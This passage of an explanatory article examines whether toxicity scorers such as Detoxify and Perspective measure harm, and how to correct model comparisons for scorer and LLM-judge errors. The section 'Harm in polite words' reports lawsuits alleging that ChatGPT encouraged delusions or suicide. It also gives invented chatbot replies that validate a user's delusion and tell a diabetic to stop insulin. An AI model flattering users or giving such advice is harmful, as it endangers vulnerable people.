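| Posts and comments offered, including hidden ones | −16.5 (23%) | no clear change | no clear change |
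| Clicks to open a comment section | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | not measured |
| Toxicity score of people's own posts | −0.011 (30%) | −0.019 (25%) | no clear change |

An index combining all the measures of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media, so some of the lost time probably moved there. When the researchers calculated standard errors by person, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10 percent level, although the fall on Facebook remained significant at the 5 percent level.

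Hiding toxic comments led people to use Facebook and YouTube less and open fewer comment sections, and it didn't noticeably increase posting or reactions on Facebook or Twitter. This is fairly good evidence that toxic posts don't reduce participation on average, but they may still drive some people out. Suppose abuse makes one user in ten spend 10 fewer minutes a day online and the other nine spend 2 more. Average use would still rise by 0.8 minutes. The sample also included only active users, so it missed anyone who had already quit.

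The experiment also can't show which of the hidden posts people missed. Detoxify gives high scores to friendly swearing as well as to abuse, and the threshold of 0.3 is low. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues interpret a score of 0.3 as meaning that three in ten raters would call the post toxic, but this is doubtful because Unitary trained the model on yes/no labels.

The last row of the table is more favorable to the classifiers. People who saw fewer high-scoring posts also wrote posts with lower scores, which suggests that whatever Detoxify detects can spread from one user to another.

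### Time spent and wellbeing

People may spend less time on a site without being worse off, since someone can hate a nasty argument and still be unable to stop reading it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore asked participants about their wellbeing after the six weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups. But only 384 people answered, and the researchers warn against treating the result as definitive. By the usual formula, a simple comparison with that many respondents would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations or more, so the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

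A separate survey experiment with 4,120 Americans tested single posts. Participants copied out a post, could click to see the comments under it, and then stated the lowest payment they would accept for copying out 100 more posts. The lowest bidder would get the job, so the answers had real consequences. If a post was unpleasant to read, people should have demanded more.

Some participants saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, and others saw the same post about Mondays. A third group saw an obscene insult ("moron" with a swear word), and a fourth saw "You are very misguided." The table compares each toxic post with its milder version:

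| | Hateful post | Obscene insult |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective score (milder version) | 0.80 (0.29) | 0.98 (0.28) |
| People who opened the comments | +9.4 points | +2.8 points, could be chance |
| Payment demanded | +$0.62 | +$0.03, could be chance |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 (milder version) | 23.9 (35.2) | 38.9 (33.8) |

The obscene insult had a higher toxicity score than the hateful post, but people found it more entertaining than its polite version and didn't ask for more money to read similar posts. They found the hateful post less entertaining than its polite version and wanted slightly more money to read others like it. The payment result is fragile, because it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded either a pilot study or anyone who failed a comprehension check. Each type of toxicity was also tested with only one pair of posts. Still, this is some of the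 only evidence that compares toxicity scores with harm to readers, and here the scores put the obscene and hateful posts in the wrong order.

Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) tested a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. They found that it reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. Because the feed also favoured constructive dialogue, the result doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity.

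### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures the concept its users have in mind. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish between a broad concept, the more exact *construct* that researchers choose to represent it, and the instrument that produces the numbers. For toxicity classifiers, the concept is harmful language, the construct is a rude comment likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the instrument is a network trained on raters' labels. Even if the instrument captures the construct perfectly, the construct can represent the concept poorly.

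Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite Detoxify's high AUC as a sign of its quality. But that AUC comes from comparing Detoxify's scores with labels produced under the same definition of toxicity, so it can't reveal a fault in the definition. If raters' labels had nothing to do with harm, a classifier could reach an AUC of 1 and still be useless for measuring harm.

Evidence of construct validity has to come from outside the labels. For example, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how uncivil they were in political discussions online. Those who admitted to incivility also tended to write posts that Perspective scored as uncivil. This supports the validity of Perspective's scores, although one of the researchers, Lucas Dixon, had founded the Jigsaw group that built Perspective.

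A construct should also predict behaviour correctly. By Jigsaw's definition, toxic comments should make people leave, but in the browser experiment the average effect was the opposite. This is evidence against the part of the definition about leaving, though the hidden posts may well have been rude. A Detoxify score can therefore be good evidence that raters would object to a comment, even if it is poor evidence of how the comment affects readers.

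### How much raters disagree

Raters also disagree with each other, partly because their backgrounds and experiences differ. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers sought five ratings for each of the 107,620 comments.

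Raters disagreed in some way on 85 percent of the comments. This figure overstates the conflict, because one dissenter among five raters counts as disagreement. If every rater had an independent 30 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, a group of five would disagree 83 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately chose many comments with middling Perspective scores, on which raters in a pilot study had agreed least.

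Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for raters who identified as LGBTQ+ as for other raters. If 40 percent of other raters called a comment toxic, 52 percent of LGBTQ+ raters would, enough to reverse a majority vote. Raters who had experienced harassment were also more likely to call a comment toxic.

People who regularly saw others being harassed were less likely to rate comments as toxic. Their odds of doing so were 0.78 times as high, which would lower a 40 percent chance to 34 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they may have become desensitised. If so, a harmful comment could get a low rating because the rater is used to seeing abuse.

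### One score for readers who disagree

An average hides who objects to a comment. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of readers, and people judge these two invented comments:

| | Minority who call it toxic | Other readers who call it toxic | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded insult aimed at the minority | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Mildly rude remark about a film | 18% | 18% | 18% |

A perfect scorer trained to predict the share of all readers who find a comment toxic would give both comments 0.18. No threshold could separate them, although nearly everyone in the minority finds the first one toxic. Hiring a few raters at random doesn't help much either, because with five raters there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none belongs to the minority.

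Kumar and colleagues tried giving each person their own threshold for Perspective, based on that person's 20 ratings. This improved accuracy by 86 percent on average, whereas a threshold for each demographic group improved it by 22 percent. Group membership therefore seems to explain only part of the disagreement, though 20 ratings are few for choosing a personal threshold. A personal threshold can't help someone who ranks comments differently from Perspective, such as a reader who enjoys swearing but finds polite contempt painful.

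Some apparent disagreement is noise from having too few raters. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat a comment's toxicity for a group as the share of the group that would call it toxic. If that share is one half, estimating it from one rater's yes-or-no answer always gives an error of 0.5. Averaging the answers of five raters reduces the typical error to about 0.22, and averaging fifty reduces it to about 0.07.

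Amin and colleagues used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a given group, and asked people and language models to estimate that group's verdict. People tended to underestimate how many members would find a comment toxic. A single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings. A researcher could therefore use a language model to report separate estimates for several groups instead of one overall score. An overall average often represents small or very specific groups worst, but Amin and colleagues warn that the model's estimates are also less reliable for these groups, whose views appear less often in training data.

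### Political incivility

Political scientists often use toxicity scores to measure incivility. For instance, *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) counts a post by an American legislator as uncivil if Detoxify's original model scores it above 0.82, a cut-off based on hand-labelled posts. By this measure, 24,242 of the legislators' tweets, or 0.8 percent, were uncivil.

The evidence for using toxicity scores to measure harm to people is weak. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) in which Perspective's F1 score on congressional tweets never rose above 0.33. If precision and sensitivity were equal at that score, about two thirds of the tweets Perspective flagged were not uncivil, and it missed about two thirds of the uncivil ones.

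A low F1 can partly result from rarity. If a share π of tweets is uncivil, flagging every tweet gives an F1 of

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

A threshold of 0 flags every tweet, so the best F1 can't be lower than the F1 from flagging everything. A best F1 of 0.33 therefore implies that at most about 20 percent of the tweets were uncivil. If the share was close to 20 percent, Perspective did hardly better than flagging every tweet.

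Toxicity scores don't always track harm, partly because politicians can be uncivil without being crude. According to conference notes on snurb.info, a study of tweets about immigration found that profanity and insults got the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination and character assassination did not score highly. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found that people saw significant differences in incivility between three news programmes, but Perspective's scores didn't reliably distinguish them. This result is especially relevant to language models because comparing two models, like comparing two programmes, means averaging the scores of many texts from each.

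*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses a written scale from 0 (civil) to 3 instead of the toxicity definition. Its researchers told GPT-4.1 to score text on this scale by looking for insults, contempt and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy, without penalising criticism of policy. This is an improvement because anyone can read the scale and dispute it, but the results still need checking against people's judgements.

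Even a perfect measure of incivility would not measure harm. *We Should Not Get Rid of Incivility Online* (Masullo Chen, Muddiman and colleagues, 2019) disputes the common assumption that incivility is always bad.

### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Hate speech is closer than rudeness to what most people mean by harmful language, but it is much rarer. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful.

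The researchers judged scorers by *average precision*. To compute it, one goes down the list of tweets from the highest score to the lowest, notes the precision at each hateful tweet, and averages the results. These are Perspective's figures, in percent, using its identity-attack score:

| Language | Earlier research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
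| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |

Across all scorers, languages and countries, average precision was 40 percent on the earlier datasets, 87.2 percent on HateCheck and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Perspective did better than the open hate speech classifiers in every language except German.

The drop looks worse than it is because a random ordering has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts in the dataset. That share is about 0.7 percent for the tweets but 69 percent for the English HateCheck sentences. The scorers were therefore about 13 times better than chance on real tweets, and their HateCheck results were less impressive than they appear.

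Rarity is only part of the explanation. On average, 32 percent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, so a scorer that confuses the two will pick out many more offensive tweets than hateful ones. Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models make too many errors to moderate hate speech without human review.

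### Harm in polite words

Some harmful text isn't rude. Since August 2025, several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and point people to support. A toxicity scorer would be the wrong tool for investigating most of these allegations, whether or not they are true.

A chatbot's answer can harm someone even if it would get a low toxicity score. In two invented examples, a chatbot tells a user who believes that her neighbours are broadcasting her thoughts, "You have noticed something real, and you should trust yourself," and tells a man with diabetes, "Since you feel so much better, you can safely stop your insulin this week." Both answers are friendly, and raters who followed Jigsaw's definition would have little reason to call either one toxic. A scorer that had learned perfectly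 from such raters would therefore score both near zero.

A scorer also lacks the information to recognise the danger. The first answer would be harmless advice to a scientist with a surprising result, and only the user's message shows that it is harmful here. The second is dangerous because of a medical fact. Such answers may even count as less toxic under the definition, since warmth and flattery give a user reasons to stay in the conversation.

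Comparing models by their mean toxicity scores can therefore make the safer model look worse. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of 1,000 answers, and all its answers score 0.001. Another gives no dangerous advice but swears in 20 of its 1,000 answers, all jokes, which score 0.95, while the rest score 0.001. The second chatbot's mean score is about 20 times as high, although most people would consider it safer.

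A direct test of whether toxicity scores track harm would randomly assign people to chatbots with different scores and measure their wellbeing over several weeks. The chatbots would have to be otherwise alike, including in accuracy and helpfulness, or any difference in wellbeing might have nothing to do with toxicity. The browser experiment is a useful model, but a chatbot trial would need many more participants to detect a small effect on wellbeing.

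### The case for a narrow instrument

Defenders of toxicity scores can reply that abuse is itself a harm. A threat or a racist insult wrongs the person who receives it, even if that person keeps reading and feels fine a month later. Rieder and Skop cite the legal scholar Brian Leiter, who counts emotional distress and injuries to dignity among the real harms of online speech. On this view, a rater who correctly recognises abuse has identified a harm without needing to show that readers left.

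This reply is convincing for a chatbot that insults its user but much weaker for a benchmark, where a model may continue a web sentence with a swear word that isn't aimed at anyone and that no one reads. Such a continuation is at most evidence of what the model might write to someone, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether real users' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts.

Scores are also useful for finding abuse, even when they measure it poorly. In a collection where fewer than one text in a hundred is hateful, finding the hateful texts takes much less work if people read the highest-scoring texts first instead of reading at random. A person checks each text, so false alarms don't enter the final count.

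A narrow instrument can be good if its users state what it covers. The developer of a homework helper for children has good reason to check how often it swears at them or calls them stupid, and Detoxify is a sensible place to start. A report that Detoxify flagged 3 of 10,000 answers for rude or abusive language would be accurate and useful. Calling the other 9,997 answers safe would require separate tests of whether the helper gives dangerous advice, encourages delusions or responds badly to a child in distress.

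## Comparing models when the scorer makes mistakes

Even a developer who only wants to know how often a chatbot is rude or abusive has to allow for the scorer's errors. The developer can measure those errors against human labels, then use statistical methods to correct the comparison between two models. The arithmetic is simple, but the correction can require thousands of labels when toxic outputs are rare.

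### The flag-rate equation

Suppose a share π of a model's outputs is toxic. The toxic outputs that the scorer flags make up sensitivity × π of all outputs, and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake make up false positive rate × (1 − π). Adding the two gives

flag rate = sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

or, with the terms rearranged,

flag rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × π

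If the scorer has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the first term:

difference in flag rates = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × difference in prevalence

As long as the classifier's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate, the model with more toxic outputs has the higher flag rate, but the gap between the models shrinks. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, models with 1 and 3 percent toxic outputs have flag rates of 5.75 and 7.25 percent. The gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1.5. The ratio falls much further, from 3 to about 1.3, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both flag rates.

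In the best case, even a poor scorer will rank models correctly if it scores enough of their outputs.

### How the better model can rank worse

Models write different kinds of text, and scorers misread some kinds more than others, so equal error rates are a strong assumption. When the error rates differ from one model to another, the scorer has *differential error*. Here are two invented models with 10,000 outputs each:

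| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Toxic outputs flagged | 180 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 294 | 97 |
| Flag rate | 4.7% | 2.5% |

Model A is less toxic than model B, but the classifier flags nearly twice as many of A's outputs. This could happen if A's insults and jokes contain swearing, while B's outputs are worded politely even when they are contemptuous. Scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

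When toxicity is rare, a slightly higher false positive rate on the better model can hide which model is better. Suppose 1 percent of one model's outputs and 2 percent of another's are toxic, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 on both. If its false positive rate is about 5.8 percent on the first model and 5 percent on the second, it flags the same share of outputs from each. Detecting such a small difference in false positive rates would take about 12,500 labelled harmless outputs per model.

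Even a highly accurate classifier can lead to wrong conclusions. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) used comment labels from Perspective that were 92 percent accurate, with an F1 score of 0.79. In regressions on those labels, the errors hid one real relationship and produced a false one.

### Turning the equation round

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. It solves the flag-rate equation for prevalence:

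π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For model A this gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87, or 2 percent, and for model B (0.0247 − 0.01)/0.49, or 3 percent, which restores the true order.

The formula gets the order right only because it uses each model's own error rates. Suppose a researcher, to save money, uses an average sensitivity of 0.7 and an average false positive rate of 0.02 for both models. The estimates become 4.0 percent for A and 0.7 percent for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 2.3 points to 3.3 because the formula divides it by a number below 1.

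Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and two other models judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

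The problem was visible here in *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity minus false positive rate. One judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. But this check can miss the problem. On mathematics questions the two J values were statistically compatible and the models were almost exactly tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. These tests measured correctness, not toxicity, though the algebra is the same.

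### Why the correction struggles when toxicity is rare

Human labels only estimate the error rates, and the uncertainty carries over to the corrected prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. Let a be the sensitivity, b the false positive rate, f the flag rate and n the number of scored outputs. If people have labelled m₁ toxic and m₀ harmless outputs, then

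variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + π² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²

Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen outputs from model A and find 10 toxic ones. Even if the estimated error rates happen to be exactly right, the corrected prevalence is 2 percent plus or minus 1.8 points. Nearly 90 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so scoring more outputs would hardly narrow that range.

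Like the estimates that assume stable densities, the corrected figure can be negative, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This could happen often for a chatbot with very few toxic outputs, and the zero would mean only that the scorer's false alarms had obscured the real cases.

If a scorer has low sensitivity, a count of zero is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents' conversations and reported no defects in one set. No correction can recover the true rate in that set from the count of zero.

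With 500 labels available, a researcher could also ignore the scorer and count. The count of toxic labels alone gives a margin of about 1.2 points for model A, which is narrower than the 1.8 points after correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth making. If the scorer classifies toxic and harmless texts equally well, each with probability q, and the number of scored outputs is unlimited, the correction beats counting only if

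π(1 − π) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

For a scorer that is right 95 percent of the time, prevalence must be between about 6 and 94 percent. For one that is right 99 percent of the time, the lower limit is still about 1 percent. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

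### Correcting a large scored sample with a small labelled one

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, skips the error rates and measures directly how far the scorer overcounts or undercounts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for statistical estimates in general. For model A it could go like this (the counts in the labelled sample are invented):

1. The scorer flags 474 of 10,000 outputs, or 4.74 percent.
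2. The researcher picks 500 of these outputs at random, and people call 11 of them toxic, or 2.2 percent.
3. The scorer has flagged 25 of the same 500, or 5.0 percent, so it overcounts by 2.8 points.
4. Subtracting the overcount from the full flag rate gives 4.74 − 2.8, or 1.94 percent.
5. The researcher does the same for model B, with 500 labels of B's own outputs.

The method works for average scores as well as flags, and the scorer doesn't have to be calibrated. However, the labelled outputs must be a random sample of outputs from the model being measured.

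A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ for how much to rely on the scorer:

estimate = toxic share of labelled outputs + λ × (flag rate of all outputs − flag rate of labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is a plain count of human labels. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless scorer gets a weight near zero and has little effect on the estimate. For model A the best weight is about 0.4.

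These are the approximate 95 percent margins, in percentage points, for 10,000 scored and 500 labelled outputs per model:

| Method | Model A (true rate 2%) | Model B (true rate 3%) | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | ±0.4, around 4.7% | ±0.3, around 2.5% | ±0.5, wrong order |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 | ±1.5 | ±1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | ±1.8 | ±2.4 | ±3.0 |
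| Original prediction-powered method | ±1.6 | ±1.4 | ±2.1 |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 | ±1.3 | ±1.6 |

The raw flag rates are by far the most precise estimates, but they are also the only biased ones. PPI++ has the narrowest margin of the unbiased methods, but that margin is still wider than the true difference of 1 point, so 1,000 labels can't establish which of these models is less toxic.

The one real advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction over prediction-powered inference is that it can use labels from a collection with a different share of toxic texts, provided that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. For example, in a half-toxic collection with A's error rates, the scorer would flag 46.5 percent of texts, which is 3.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 3.5 points to A's flag rate and give 8.2 percent, four times the true figure.

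Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Fiedler's results are a strong argument against reusing labels when comparing models, because reuse assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on each model, and differential error violates that assumption. In the biology test, only PPI++ with labels from each model ranked the models correctly, and even it put Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 5.

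Researchers also have to decide in advance which outputs people will label. Most prediction-powered methods assume this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which extends them to rankings where earlier results determine which models people compare next. Someone who keeps adding labels until two models' scores are clearly different can't use the ordinary margins of error.

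### Certifying one model: *Noisy but Valid*

Some developers only want to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, not how the model ranks against others. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small human-labelled sample and a large sample labelled by an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the model fails too often and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. The aim is to certify an unacceptable model at most 5 percent of the time.

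The first step uses the flag-rate equation to convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flags. If the developer of model A tolerates 5 percent toxic outputs, the limit on flags is 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05, or 7.35 percent. The second step lowers this limit to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With the samples used above, the limit falls to about 5.9 percent, and model A passes, with 4.7 percent of its outputs flagged.

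For model B the final limit is about 2.1 percent, because the scorer misses half of B's toxic outputs. B isn't certified because its flag rate is 2.5 percent, even though its true rate of 3 percent is acceptable. A test based on the 500 human labels alone would certify any model with at most 3.4 percent toxic labels, so both models would typically pass. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when adding the scorer gives a test more power than human labels alone, and neither model meets it with these error rates and such rare toxicity.

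The method assumes that both samples are random draws from the same source, that each output has one correct label, which people know, and that the judge does better than chance. The developer must also choose the judge using separate data. The 5 percent guarantee is approximate because the proof adds an error term, which shrinks as the samples and the number of labelled failures grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare.

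The Jigsaw experiments tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, as toxicity classifiers on comments from the first Jigsaw contest. They didn't measure how often a chatbot writes toxic text. A "failure" was a comment that the classifier labelled wrongly. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged each comment and the classifier's answer twice, with two different prompts, and the researchers counted a failure only if both verdicts went against the classifier.

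They repeated the test 1,000 times for each setting, with tolerated failure rates from 1 to 99 percent. Wrong certifications stayed at about the intended 5 percent. When the judge was good, the test missed fewer acceptable classifiers than a test using only human labels. Prediction-powered methods often did even better, especially with poor judges. A similar experiment on unsafe answers from the chatbot Alpaca-7B, which is closer to the problem of grading a chatbot, showed the same pattern.

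In simulations with 100 human labels and a judge sensitivity of 0.95, the test kept wrong certifications below 5 percent even at false positive rates of up to about 0.7. Once the false positive rate reached 0.5, however, using the judge was no better than using the human labels alone. The test therefore becomes more conservative when the judge is bad, while a raw flag rate becomes misleading.

Small labelled samples can give very inaccurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues describe four samples of 25 tweets, all with the same classifier and judge, in which the estimated false positive rate was 0.53, 0.00, 0.16 and 0.08. They picked these samples to illustrate different outcomes, so the spread is wider than usual. In the first sample, the overestimate raised the limit on flags so much that the classifier passed the test with a failure rate of 41 percent, although the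 tolerance was 30 percent.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using limits on the judge's error rates that they are confident in, such as a false positive rate below 0.1. Feng and colleagues found that such limits help most with fewer than 50 labels, but wrong limits can lead to more wrong certifications. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

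### Labels needed to separate 1 percent from 2 percent

For two models with true rates π₁ and π₂, the usual rule for comparing proportions is

labels per model = 7.84 × [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂)] / (π₁ − π₂)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

| True rates | Random labels needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
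| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.1% | about 163,000 |

Distinguishing a toxicity rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent therefore takes roughly 4,600 labelled outputs in total, or 23,000 ratings if five people read each one. Only about 70 of those outputs would be toxic. With 500 labelled outputs per model, the chance of detecting the difference would be about one in four.

A scorer can reduce the number of labels needed, but a typical one doesn't reduce it much. With PPI++, an unlimited number of scored outputs, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the researcher needs about 1,950 labels per model. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, about 800 are enough. The scorer saves much labelling only if its false positive rate is lower than the prevalence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes software for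 these calculations.

Researchers can also label fewer outputs by sampling high-scoring ones at a higher rate and weighting the results to compensate, as Welbl and colleagues did. This works well if most toxic outputs score high. If many score near zero, the few that are sampled get large weights and make the estimate unstable.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can follow a written definition and take context into account, so it might make fewer errors than Detoxify. Recent evidence suggests that it often does. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7 and compared the averages with ratings from ten current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Across all the prompts and scales they tried, the models' average ratings were off by 0.16 points. Detoxify's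 ratings were 1.03 points too low and Perspective's were 0.82 points too low.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores to the 1-to-7 scale, which treats a probability as a rating of severity. The test sentences also came from a language model told to vary their toxicity, so they were probably easier to tell apart than the outputs of two modern chatbots.

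Even a fairly high correlation with human ratings leaves room for many errors. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* reports correlations of 0.77 and 0.72 for two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemma 3 4B, on the English part of a multilingual version of RealToxicityPrompts. The squared correlations are 0.59 and 0.52, so each model's scores left over 40 percent of the variation in human ratings unexplained. The researchers then used Gemma because it cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4.1-nano.

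Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that giving the judge detailed prompts with examples cut its average error on toxicity from 0.21 points to 0.12. A scale from −3 to 3 raised ratings by 0.31 on average, probably because judges treated zero as "neutral". The choice of judge model mattered more than the prompt or the scale, and none was consistently best.

The prompt affected earlier models far more. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on comments, half of them toxic. With Jigsaw's definition in the prompt, its sensitivity was 0.84 and its precision 0.69. Without the definition, the figures were 0.13 and 0.85. These results imply that it flagged about 61 percent of comments with the definition and 8 percent without it. In a separate test on Reddit's moderation rules, OpenAI's update of GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023 lowered the median sensitivity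 from 0.63 to 0.40, although the prompts and comments stayed the same. A judge model run through a commercial service can therefore change, as Perspective did, unless the provider keeps old versions available.

*Guard models*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. If a guard model's weights are public, anyone can keep a fixed copy. But guard models' categories usually include subjects such as crime and weapons, so a flag may have nothing to do with rudeness. Guard models also make mistakes, as the safety classifier in the knowledge-editing study did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed with each other more on safety and cultural sensitivity than on criteria that require less interpretation, and that the language and style of an answer affected their agreement.

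Better judges reduce the problem, because a judge that makes few errors can't make many more on one chatbot than on another. But the flag-rate equation still applies to every judge, and Fiedler's judges, which were modern language models, had very different error rates on two chatbots. Researchers therefore still need human labels for each chatbot's outputs to check whether a judge's error rates differ between them.

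### When more than one rating is reasonable

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater could reasonably call the same text toxic or not toxic. Most studies use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one answer. With a *response set*, the rater instead marks every answer that seems reasonable.

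Suppose 30 percent of raters accept only "toxic" for a sarcastic reply, 30 percent accept only "not toxic", and 40 percent accept both. If three quarters of the last group pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, only 40 percent of raters answer "toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic". If raters instead give a response set, listing every answer they accept, 70 percent include "toxic". A language model that accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when forced to choose would be wrong by the majority label, even though 40 percent of raters also accept both.

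Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as toxicity judges on Civil Comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Civil Comments recorded only one answer per rater, so the size of this difference depends on assumptions about which other answers the raters would have accepted.

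This problem also affects prediction-powered inference. If one chatbot writes more sarcastic or ambiguous replies than another, how raters resolve their doubts can change which chatbot gets more "toxic" labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Jigsaw's raters could choose "hard to say", but the usual rule for turning their answers into labels counts that as "not toxic".
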